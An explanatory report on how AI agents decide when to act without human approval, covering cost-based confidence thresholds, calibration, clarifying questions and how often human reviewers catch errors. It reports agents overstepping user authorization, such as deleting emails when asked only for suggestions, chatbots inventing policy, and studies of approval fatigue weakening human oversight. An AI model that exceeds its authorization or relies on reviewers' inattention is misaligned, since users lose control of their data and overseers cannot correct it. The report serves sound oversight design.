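# Confidence thresholds for AI agents that act without human approval

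## What a confidence gate decides

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending messages. An online shop might use one for customer service, where it can answer questions about the returns policy, issue refunds, and delete customers' accounts. Mistakes in these actions differ in how easily they can be corrected. Staff can correct a wrong answer with a second message. A wrong refund costs the shop money that it may not get back. If the agent deletes the wrong account, the account and its order history may be permanently lost.

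A gate is the rule or program that decides, before each action, whether an agent goes ahead or escalates, which means stopping to hand the decision to a person. A gate can also block the action outright. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) place the gate after the agent has proposed an action and before that action has any external effect.

A confidence gate lets an agent act without asking when its confidence, p, is at or above a fixed threshold, τ (tau). The confidence is the estimated probability that the proposed action is right. Suppose a customer tells a shop that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, finds a price of $40 and proposes a refund with p at 0.93. If the shop has set τ at 0.90, the agent issues the refund at once, but if τ is 0.95, the proposal goes into a staff member's queue.

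Working gates usually add other conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample rule that escalates an action to a person if its estimated chance of success is below the threshold, it is on a list of irreversible actions, or it costs more than the agent's spending limit. Under that rule, the account deletion goes to a person even at a confidence of 0.999. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly advises developers to require human oversight for cancelled orders, large refunds and payments until they have more reason to trust the agent.

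### The two errors

A gate can fail by letting the agent act when it should have asked, so that the shop refunds the wrong order, or by making it ask when it could have acted. In the second case, a staff member approves a refund that was fine all along, and the customer has waited an afternoon unnecessarily. Both errors cost money. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on moderating online content, calculates the cost of a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly wage, and the cost of an undetected mistake as the business lost when customers leave because of it.

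An agent with no explicit gate faces the same two errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that every tool call is also a decision not to ask.

Suppose the shop logs 100 proposed refunds with the confidence of each, and staff later determine which were right. The figures here are invented. The last three columns show the result of setting the gate's threshold at that row's confidence.

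| Confidence | Proposed refunds | Right | Wrong | Issued without asking | Wrong refunds issued | Right refunds escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts wrong refunds from 10 to 2 but raises needless escalations from 10 to 42. With these scores, no threshold brings both errors to zero, so the shop has to choose between fewer wrong refunds and fewer needless escalations.

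As the threshold rises, staff have to review more cases for each wrong refund prevented. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.80 sends 20 more cases to staff and prevents 10 wrong refunds, or two reviews for each one prevented, assuming staff catch them all. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 sends 40 more cases and prevents 8, or five reviews for each. Whether five reviews are worthwhile depends on how much a wrong refund costs the shop, and they might be easier to justify if the action were deleting an account.

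A wrong refund is easier to notice than a needless escalation, because the refund shows up as a loss in the accounts, while the escalation produces an approved ticket that makes the gate appear to be working. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a high threshold is less safe than it seems, because people who face constant requests for confirmation start to approve them without reading.

### What the score has to be good at

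Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles without escalating. In the table, coverage is 40 percent at a threshold of 0.95 and 80 percent at 0.80. It measures how much work the gate takes off the staff, but not how well the agent does that work. To judge that, the shop needs to know two more things about the score.

One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and results. A calibrated agent is right in 95 percent of the cases where its confidence is 0.95 and in 80 percent of the cases where it is 0.80. The agent in the table is perfectly calibrated, since 38 of 40 is 95 percent, 32 of 40 is 80 percent, and 10 of 20 is 50 percent. If it had also given the middle group a confidence of 0.95, a shop with its threshold at 0.95 would expect 5 percent of the 80 refunds issued to be wrong, which is 4, but 10 would be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant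 bias in confidence amounts to a hidden shift in the threshold. If an agent overstates its chances by ten points, a threshold of 0.90 lets it act when its actual chance of being right is only 0.80. An agent that understates its chances sends cases to the queue that it could have handled itself.

The other is discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right actions from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right action has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the 100 refunds above, the AUROC is about 0.76.

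An agent can be perfectly calibrated without any ability to discriminate between right and wrong decisions. Suppose it gives all 100 refunds a confidence of 0.80, and 80 of them are right. Its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5. A threshold at or below 0.80 lets all 100 refunds through, including the 20 mistakes, and a threshold above 0.80 sends all 100 to the staff. The shop could get either result without a confidence score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant score to explain why calibration alone does not make confidence informative.

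A model can also separate right from wrong cases perfectly while being very poorly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a model whose scores sit just above 0.5 for one class of cases and just below it for the other. Suppose an agent handling refunds gives every correct refund a score of 0.51 and every incorrect one 0.49. A shop that took these scores at face value and set its threshold at 0.90 would escalate every refund, whereas a threshold of 0.50 would approve all the correct refunds and escalate all the incorrect ones.

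One of these defects is easier to repair than the other. With a log of past results, the shop can relabel the second agent's 0.51 as "nearly certain" and its 0.49 as "nearly certainly wrong", which makes that agent an excellent one. Relabelling can't help the agent that gives 0.80 to everything, because its scores don't separate right decisions from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make the general point in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, where they compare a real score with an ideal one that ranks every correct decision above every incorrect one. With ideal ranking, an agent that is right 80 times in 100 could reach 80 percent coverage with no errors. At that coverage, the agent in the table gets 70 out of 80 right, or 87.5 percent, so it falls 12.5 points short. Rabanser and Papernot find that recalibration does little to close such a gap, because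 it rescales the scores but rarely changes their order.

Only a better ranking or a more accurate agent can reduce both errors, whereas moving the threshold reduces at most one of them.

### Three meanings of "sure"

Whether an agent's action is "right" depends on at least three questions, which this report has so far treated as one. It is easy to answer one of them and think you have answered them all.

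Before the agent refunds the kettle, it needs the correct order, the price the customer paid and the shop's actual policy. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a checklist for customer-service agents that covers whether the details in a tool call came from the user or an earlier lookup, whether claims about policy match the policy document, and whether lookups confirm the stated prices and account details. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), chatbots sometimes fill a gap with an invented answer that sounds like company policy.

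An agent may be uncertain whether its action will work. Even when it has the facts right, a refund may go to an expired card, or go out twice because the payment system was slow to respond and the agent tried again. This uncertainty is about the tools and the world they act on, so checking the order history more carefully doesn't remove it.

One question is whether the user authorized the action. Suppose a customer writes in anger, "I'm done with this shop," and the agent deletes their account. The agent found the right account and the deletion tool worked, but the customer wanted an apology and hadn't asked for the account to be deleted.

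In practice, the third question can have a different answer from the other two. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent produces the list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. The deleted messages were only promotions, so she lost nothing that mattered, but she had asked only for suggestions.

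Their benchmark tested four language models on 286 tasks, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, for 6,864 attempts in all. The agents were technically able to go beyond what the user had authorized, since being able to delete a file is not the same as having permission to delete it. They completed the task in 6,327 attempts, and in 1,209 of those (19.1 percent) they also did something unauthorized. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, completion rates had no correlation with rates of overstepping. The overall rate of overstepping was also about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) as at high (19.1 percent). These rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because the tasks derive from 44 documented cases of overstepping and contain pressures towards it. Even so, an agent's high chance of completing a task is poor evidence that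 the user has authorized the way it does so.

An action is right only if the answer to all three questions is yes, so p can be no higher than the agent's confidence in the least certain answer. An agent that is 98 percent sure of the account and 97 percent sure of the deletion tool, but only 60 percent sure that the customer meant it, should report at most 0.60. If it reports 0.97, it is reporting only its confidence in the tool.

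Even a well-calibrated confidence score of 0.60 isn't enough for the gate to determine what to do next. Lin and colleagues note that when a fact is missing, the agent should look it up or hand the case over, but when the request is ambiguous, it should ask the user. It also matters whom the agent asks. A support colleague can check an order number, but only the customer knows whether she wanted her account deleted.

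Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested splitting an agent's confidence score in two. The agents rated their confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the request seemed, and they asked the user a question when the second rating was high. Half the tasks were deliberately vague. On simulated household chores, averaged over five models, the split improved F1 by 73 percent over agents with a single confidence score. F1 is a measure that rewards asking about the vague tasks and penalizes asking about the clear ones. Ordinary requests are presumably vague less than half the time, so the benefit in daily use could be smaller.

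Another problem with authorization is that nobody may ever learn whether the agent's judgment was correct. Bhatia and Neuman separate two checks that people tend to treat as one. Whether an action obeys the rules, such as a budget or a list of permitted files, has a yes-or-no answer that a program can confirm afterwards. They argue that whether it matched the user's intention has no such answer, because the intention was in the user's head and later feedback mostly records what the user was willing to tolerate. If they are right, the "Right" column of the refund table is partly guesswork for authorization, and calibration can't be measured reliably.

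That seems too strong for the clear cases. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a human annotator and the automated judge agreed on whether the agent had overstepped in 97 of 100 sampled runs. But the researchers had listed in advance which actions would count as overstepping, and a shop does not have that list for every customer who writes in.

### Decision theory, the law of proof and research on abstention

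Three bodies of work bear on how sure an agent should be before it acts. One is decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use it to show that once someone has assigned costs to a wrong action and to an escalation, a single confidence threshold, τ, gives the lowest expected cost. The proof assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated and that someone can assign those costs, which is easier for a $40 kettle than for an account containing ten years of family photographs.

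Courts were deciding how sure to be long before software existed, and the law of proof records the standards they chose and their arguments about whether probability alone is ever enough. The choice of standard can decide a case. Before *In re Winship* (1970) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, a judge had found under the ordinary civil standard that a 12-year-old stole $112, and conceded that the proof might not meet the criminal standard.

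Machine-learning research on abstention studies systems that may decline to answer. Rabanser and Papernot trace the formal idea to work by Chow in 1957. Abstention research supplies the measures described above and methods for choosing a threshold from test data. Besides confidence, *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, considers whether a question can be answered at all and whether answering it would fit human values.

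Lin and colleagues observe that most work on uncertainty in language models still concerns systems that answer one question at a time. Unlike a chatbot that declines a question, an agent that stops halfway through a task may already have changed something in the world. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an assistant pays the holding deposit on a rented flat, and the letting agency's software then requires the renter's full bank history. A security monitor correctly halts the application, but the renter loses the deposit.

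## Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The shop with 100 logged refunds had to decide whether stopping one wrong refund was worth five staff reviews. Suppose a review costs $5, counting the staff member's time and the customer's wait, and a wrong refund for a kettle costs the shop $40. Five reviews cost $25 and save $40, so they are worth doing. If it took ten reviews to stop one wrong refund, they would cost $50, and the shop would do better to accept the mistake.

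The same comparison works for a single action. Let c_w be the error cost, the loss when the agent takes a wrong action, and c_e the review cost, the cost of one escalation. An agent with confidence p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so if right actions cost nothing, acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Escalating costs c_e whether or not the agent had it right. The agent should act when

(1 − p)c_w ≤ c_e

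Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives the threshold:

p ≥ τ = 1 − c_e/c_w = 1 − 1/R

The cost ratio R is c_w/c_e, the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of a review. It is worth paying for up to R reviews to prevent one error, and at a confidence of τ, one action in R is wrong. For the kettle, a wrong refund costs $40 and a review costs $5, so R is 8 and τ is 0.875. The agent's confidence was 0.93, so the expected loss from issuing the refund is 7 percent of $40, or $2.80. That is less than the cost of a review, so the agent should issue the refund.

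Applied to all 100 refunds, the rule gives the lowest total cost of the available policies. A threshold of 0.95 lets through 2 wrong refunds and sends 60 cases to staff, which costs $380. A threshold of 0.80 lets through 10 wrong refunds and sends 20 cases to staff, which costs $500. Reviewing every refund also costs $500, and letting every refund through costs $800. The rule's threshold of 0.875 costs $380, the same as 0.95, because no refund has a score between 0.80 and 0.95 and both thresholds therefore send the same cases to staff.

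DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove the rule for language-model agents by tracking the total cost as the threshold rises. At each step, the cases at that confidence switch from acting to escalating. Each one adds c_e in review and saves (1 − τ)c_w in expected errors. The saving is larger until τ reaches 1 − 1/R and smaller from then on, so the total falls to a single low point and then climbs. (The low point is a single value only if scores can land anywhere near it, unlike those in the refund table.)

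Chow (1970) derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* as the best rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems, following work from 1957. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, restates it with an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of T: the system commits to a label if its probability is above 1 − T, and otherwise rejects the case. In units of the error cost, the agent's review cost is c_e/c_w, or 1/R. Setting T to this value gives the threshold 1 − 1/R.

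To apply the rule, a system needs to know only which side of the threshold the true probability lies on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a rejection cost of 0.2, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. But an inaccurate score can still put a case on the wrong side. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when the scores are only estimates, as they always are in practice. They prefer to choose the threshold using a system's error rates on test data. The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every wrong action, and few reviewers do.

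### Three thresholds and a tenfold mistake

The table keeps the cost of a review at $5 and raises the cost of an error. A $50 error might be a wrong refund, a $5,000 error a mistaken order to a supplier, and a $50,000 error a payment to the wrong company. The last two columns give the correct threshold if the shop has misjudged the cost of an error by a factor of ten.

| Estimated error cost | R | τ | τ if the true cost is a tenth | τ if the true cost is ten times higher |
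|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 | 90% | 0% | 99% |
| $5,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 99.99% |
| $50,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

The 0% in the top row is a case where an error costs no more than a review, so the agent should never ask.

Underestimating a loss by a factor of ten makes the error rate the gate allows, 1/R, ten times too high, whether the loss is $500 or $500,000. Measuring the mistake in percentage points is misleading because the change in the threshold shrinks as the stakes rise. Underestimating a $500 loss as $50 puts the threshold 9 points too low, while underestimating a $500,000 loss as $50,000 puts it only 0.009 points too low. The practical difficulty at high stakes is that the agent's scores have to distinguish an error rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000.

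Underestimating the cost of an error wastes more money than overestimating it by the same factor. If the shop believes an error costs $50 and it really costs $500, the agent will act without review at 90 percent confidence. The expected loss is then $50, which a $5 review would have prevented, so the shop wastes $45. If the shop believes an error costs $500 and it really costs $50, it wastes at most $4.50, by spending $5 to review an action at just under 99 percent confidence and avoid an expected loss of 50 cents. These limits depend only on the review cost and the factor by which the estimate is off, so they are the same for a $50,000 payment.

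In the example of the 100 refunds, overestimating the loss per error also costs less than underestimating it. If the true loss is $40, the right threshold costs the shop $380. If the shop estimates the loss at $400, it reviews everything and spends $500. If it estimates $4, it reviews nothing and loses $800. A shop that is unsure should probably lean towards the higher estimate, though these totals don't account for Bhatia and Neuman's warning about staff who stop reading the requests.

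### Doing nothing as a third choice

An agent that isn't sure enough to act doesn't always need to ask. When the customer writes "I'm done with this shop", and there is only a small chance that she wants her account deleted, the agent may do best to leave the account alone unless she asks for deletion.

Doctors have the same three choices. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) divides the probability that a patient has a disease into three ranges. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat without further tests above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between, letting the result decide. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

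In *Clinical decision theory*, Habbema (1995) considers a patient who may have deep venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein. An untreated clot kills 10 percent of patients, and treatment with blood thinners reduces that to 2 percent. The same drugs cause fatal bleeding in 1 percent of patients without a clot. Treatment therefore lowers the risk of death by 8 percentage points if there is a clot and raises it by 1 point if there isn't.

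If no further test is possible, the expected harms of treating and not treating are equal when 8p = 1 − p, so p is one ninth, or 11.1 percent. Above that probability, the doctor should treat even a patient who probably doesn't have a clot, because missing a clot is eight times worse than treating a healthy person. In general, when the only choice is between acting and doing nothing, the threshold is the harm of a wrong action divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly doing nothing. An agent that can freeze a bank card over a suspicious payment may be in a similar position to the doctor, and may be right to act on a fairly weak suspicion.

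The doctor may also have a scan that settles the question but kills 0.2 percent of patients. Scanning is better than withholding treatment when 8p exceeds 0.2, or when p is above 2.5 percent. Treating at once is better than scanning when the added risk, 1 − p, is below 0.2, or when p is above 80 percent. This upper threshold also follows from the escalation rule, because needless treatment is five times as harmful as the scan and 1 − 1/5 is 0.80. The range of p that justifies a scan narrows as the scan becomes riskier. At a risk of about 0.9 percent, the two thresholds meet at 11.1 percent, and the doctor should never use a riskier scan.

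Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applies a version of this to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut stayed silent, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Horvitz compares the expected utility of each choice, where utility measures how good an outcome is for the user. Each choice's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the thresholds are the probabilities at which a different choice becomes the best one.

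For the account deletion, suppose that a wrong deletion costs $500, asking costs $5, and ignoring a customer who did want her account deleted costs $50, because she is annoyed and has to write again. Let p be the probability that she wants it deleted. Asking is better than doing nothing when 50p is more than 5, so when p is above 10 percent. Deleting is at least as good as asking when 500(1 − p) is no more than 5, so when p is at least 99 percent. The agent should therefore leave the account alone below 10 percent, ask between 10 and 99 percent, and delete the account at 99 percent or above. If the agent couldn't ask, the single threshold for deleting would be 500/550, or about 91 percent.

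These costs can change from minute to minute. In Horvitz's account, an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. A bigger screen also lowers it, because the window covers less of what the user is reading.

### What a question is worth

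When an agent asks a question instead of escalating, it keeps the case and acts on the answer. The value of asking is the expected loss that the answer removes, minus any loss that asking causes.

Suppose a customer has bought two kettles and asks for a refund on "the kettle". The agent is 70 percent sure which one she means, and refunding the wrong one would cost $40, so acting on its best guess has an expected loss of $12. Asking her would eliminate that loss, because she knows the answer. If the inconvenience to her is valued at $2, asking has a net value of $10. If the two kettles were instead the same model, bought at the same price on the same card, the refund would be identical either way. The agent would still be only 70 percent sure which one she meant, but asking would have a net value of minus $2. An agent that asks whenever its confidence about her meaning is below a threshold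 set above 70 percent would ask in both cases.

An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses this principle to test agents. Each task is an optimization problem in which the user knows some facts that the records lack. A solver computes the value of asking about a fact as how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if that fact stayed hidden. The tasks also include facts that look relevant but leave the best plan unchanged, to catch agents that ask about everything.

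Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make this calculation before each question. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, predicts the likely answers to each candidate question, and estimates how much those answers would improve its final choice on average. It asks the best question if the gain exceeds the cost, and otherwise acts. One test was a guessing game in which naming an animal was worth 1 point and diagnosing a patient was worth 10. When each question cost 0.01 points, this method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold, which was 0.90. Across all tasks and question costs, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. This is evidence against using one fixed threshold for both animals and diseases. It is weaker evidence against thresholds in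 general, because a threshold recomputed from each task's cost ratio would also have adjusted to the stakes.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, add that if the user can easily correct the agent afterwards, it learns what she wanted from a wrong first attempt, so asking beforehand often gains nothing. On simulated household chores, their agent satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Agents that reasoned freely, without calculating the value of information, asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning.

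Answers can also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, sets the cost of a wrong decision at 1 and proves that asking is worthwhile when the agent's chance of error exceeds the cost of asking plus the error rate of the answer. If asking has a cost of 0.05 and 3 percent of answers are wrong, the agent should ask when its chance of error is above 8 percent. The proof requires answers to be equally likely to be wrong in either direction, and the paper states that it offers no evidence on how accurate people's answers are.

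Modelling the possible answers too crudely can make a question look less useful than it is. The usual derivation of the medical thresholds treats a test as either positive or negative. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this leads to too little testing when a test gives a reading on a scale, because the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was before the test. A customer's reply is also rarely just yes or no, so an agent that plans only for those two answers could ask too seldom for the same reason.

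### Errors of different sizes

The formula includes only one error cost, but an action can often go wrong in several ways. Suppose an agent proposes to run a clean-up script on the shop's database. The script is about 99 percent likely to work as intended, but it has a 1 percent chance of deleting a report that would cost $100 to rebuild and a 0.01 percent chance of wiping the order records, a loss of $1 million.

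If the shop considers only the common mistake, R is 100/5, or 20, and τ is 0.95. The agent's confidence of 99 percent is above that, so the script runs. But the expected loss from the lost report is 1 percent of $100, or $1, and the expected loss from the wiped records is 0.01 percent of $1 million, or $100. Running the script therefore costs $101 on average, about twenty times the price of a $5 review. Nearly all of that cost comes from the wiped records, which are so unlikely that they barely affect the confidence score.

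Raising the confidence score may therefore do little to reduce the expected loss. If the agent halves the chance of deleting the report, its confidence rises from about 99 to about 99.5 percent, but the expected loss falls only from $101 to $100.50.

The formula works for this script if it uses the average cost of an error. Something goes wrong 1.01 percent of the time, and the expected loss is $101, so the average error costs $10,000 and τ is 0.9995. The next script may have the same confidence score but no access to the order records, so its threshold would be much lower. Hendrickx and colleagues describe systems with several thresholds, which suit cases where some mistakes cost more than others, but setting them takes more data. Comparing the expected loss directly with the review cost avoids the problem. This requires the agent to list the ways an action might fail and estimate the probability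 of each, which is much more demanding than giving a single confidence number.

A threshold based only on expected loss can allow actions that risk a ruinous loss. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million has an expected loss of $1, so on that basis it isn't worth a $5 review. But a small shop may not survive the loss, and nobody can be confident that the chance is one in a million when it might be one in ten thousand. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes a gate for agents that rely on stored memories. The gate allows an action only if its expected loss is within a set limit and no greater than the cost of abstaining, and the probability of a loss above that limit is below a cap. With a limit of $1,000 and a cap of one in ten million, the gate would stop the one-in-a-million action even though its expected loss is only $1.

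### When nobody knows the costs

These calculations depend on costs that are often hard to know. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju concede that in practice either cost may be uncertain or vary with the situation. Hu observes that an application may suggest what errors cost, but that the cost of rejecting a case is generally unknown. A shop, for example, knows its staff's wages but has a much vaguer idea of how an afternoon's delay affects a customer's loyalty.

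Measuring the costs doesn't always settle the threshold either. *LLM Performance Predictors*, the paper on content moderation, puts the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed mistake, which makes R about 1.6 and τ about 0.36. But moderation is a yes-or-no judgement, and a model that is 36 percent sure of one answer should give the other. As Hendrickx and colleagues note, a random guess between two labels is wrong half the time, so a review that costs more than half an error is never worthwhile. The paper's cost formula obscures this because it counts every error twice, adding a cost if the error is missed and subtracting one if it is caught, which raises the break-even confidence to 0.68. The moderation researchers chose the threshold by trying values from 0.35 to 0.70 on validation data, where the best ones were close to 0.5.

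The best reply to the objection is that any threshold implies a ratio of costs, even if nobody states it. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the two thresholds themselves, and remarks that thresholds set this way still rest on an assumed model of utility. Solving the formula for R gives R = 1/(1 − τ). A threshold of 0.90 therefore implies that one error costs as much as 10 reviews, 0.95 implies 20, and 0.99 implies 100. If a review costs $5, a shop that uses 0.95 for everything is treating a wrong refund and a wrongly deleted account as costing $100 each, which its managers might not have agreed to if asked.

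The reply has limits. If a shop copied 0.95 from a tutorial, the formula can't reveal the shop's view of costs, because it never had one. A threshold also fixes only the ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a review, so 0.95 fits a $100 error with a $5 review just as well as a $10,000 error with a $500 one. Hu proves more generally that different sets of costs can lead to identical decisions. Still, people can argue about the ratio. A manager can answer "Would you have staff check 20 refunds to stop one bad one?" more easily than "What should τ be?"

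A rough range for the relative benefits and harms is often enough. In the blood-clot example, Habbema supposes that the doctor knows only that the benefit of treatment is between 5 and 15 times its risk. The treatment threshold is then somewhere between 6 and 16 percent, so the doctor knows whether to treat any patient whose probability of a clot is outside that range. If a shop believes that an error costs between $500 and $5,000, its threshold is between 99 and 99.9 percent. The shop sends an action at 95 percent confidence to staff wherever the threshold falls in that range, and it needs a better estimate only for actions with confidence inside the range.

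Some methods limit the number of reviews instead of using costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, a 2018 paper, sets two limits on how often a classifier may decline and optimizes discrimination within them. A shop could more simply escalate as many cases as its staff have time for, starting with the least certain. But this implies a cost ratio too. With time for 20 reviews, the shop would escalate the 20 refunds at 0.50 and let the rest through, which is the right policy only if a wrong refund costs 2 to 5 times as much as a review, or $10 to $25. If a wrong refund costs $40, the shop has too few reviewers.

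## When the human reviewer misses errors

The threshold of 1 − 1/R assumes that the human reviewer decides every escalated case correctly. A staff member with 60 refunds to check before lunch will probably approve some that should be refused, and the shop then pays for both the review and the mistaken refund.

Let d be the catch rate, the share of the agent's wrong actions that a reviewer stops. Acting still costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Escalating costs c_e for the review, plus (1 − d)(1 − p)c_w for the mistakes that get past the reviewer. Assume for now that the reviewer never refuses a right action. The agent should act when

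(1 − p)c_w ≤ c_e + (1 − d)(1 − p)c_w

Subtracting the last term from both sides leaves d(1 − p)c_w ≤ c_e, because a review saves only the errors it catches. Rearranging gives

p ≥ τ = 1 − c_e/(d·c_w) = 1 − 1/(dR)

A reviewer who catches half the errors therefore leads to the same confidence threshold as a perfect reviewer who charges twice as much. The table gives the threshold for several catch rates. The last two are measured rates from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

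| Catch rate | τ at R = 5 | τ at R = 100 | τ at R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 13.6% | never escalate | 93% | 99.3% |
| 5% | never escalate | 80% | 98% |

At R = 5, if a review costs $5, a mistake costs $25. Even if the agent is certain to be wrong, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors saves only $3.40 on average, which is less than the cost of the review. Escalating can save money only when d, the share of errors the reviewer catches, is greater than 1/R.

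The formula behind the 80 percent threshold in the bottom row compares acting with escalating but leaves out doing nothing, which is the better choice here. If a wrong account deletion costs $500, deleting at 80 percent confidence has an expected loss of $100. Escalating also costs $100, because the $5 review removes only $5 of that loss. Suppose, as before, that ignoring a customer who did want her account deleted costs $50. Leaving the account alone at 80 percent confidence then costs $40 on average.

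With a perfect reviewer, the agent should escalate the deletion when its confidence is between 10 and 99 percent. With a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors, that range shrinks to between about 91 and 93 percent. With one who catches only 5 percent, the agent should never escalate, and should leave the account alone below 91 percent confidence and delete it above. A worse reviewer therefore mostly widens the range in which the agent should leave the account alone.

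Reviewers also refuse actions that were right. Let f be the share of right actions they refuse and c_f the cost of each refusal. Escalating then costs an extra f·p·c_f, and the threshold becomes

τ = (d·c_w − c_e)/(d·c_w + f·c_f)

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured both rates. People without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 who approved or denied every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 percent of the required ones, so d is 0.596 and f is 0.059. For the account deletion, the threshold is 98.3 percent with that catch rate alone and 97.4 percent when refusals of right actions are included at $50 each. If refusing a right action cost as much as taking a wrong one, the threshold would be 89 percent.

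### The study of 1,053 testers

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default, it used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for most subscribers, and published an experiment as part of its justification.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

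Only 143 testers refused a dangerous command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so placing a tester behind the check would have stopped about 5 percent of the commands that got through. Testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

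Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were fine. The rejected plans show that users do object when they see something they dislike. But a plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how often users catch errors either.

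With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. Whether the figure holds elsewhere is much less certain. Anthropic was comparing its own product with the practice it wanted to replace. The testers had nothing to lose if a command destroyed the project, so developers protecting their own code might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them read more carefully than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent reflects different people's responses, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when the command appeared.

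Other experiments have found higher catch rates. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny proposed actions, half of them malicious. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt stopped 45 percent of the malicious actions. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes produced a defect the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39 percent.

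Errors were common in all three of these experiments: 7 in 18 actions for Yan, half for Hossain and colleagues, and a hidden defect in a third of the programming tasks. Anthropic's testers encountered one dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. A useful agent is right most of the time, so routine approvals probably resemble the Anthropic study more. But the people, tasks and screens also differed between the studies, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the rarity of errors.

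Reviewers can't estimate their own catch rate. The programmers had rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. A shop could measure this rate better by copying the vendor's method and planting a few wrong refunds in the queue.

### A budget of attention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the careless approval that Bhatia and Neuman warn about. If approval fatigue sets in, d varies with the number of cases the gate sends to the reviewer, and therefore with the threshold.

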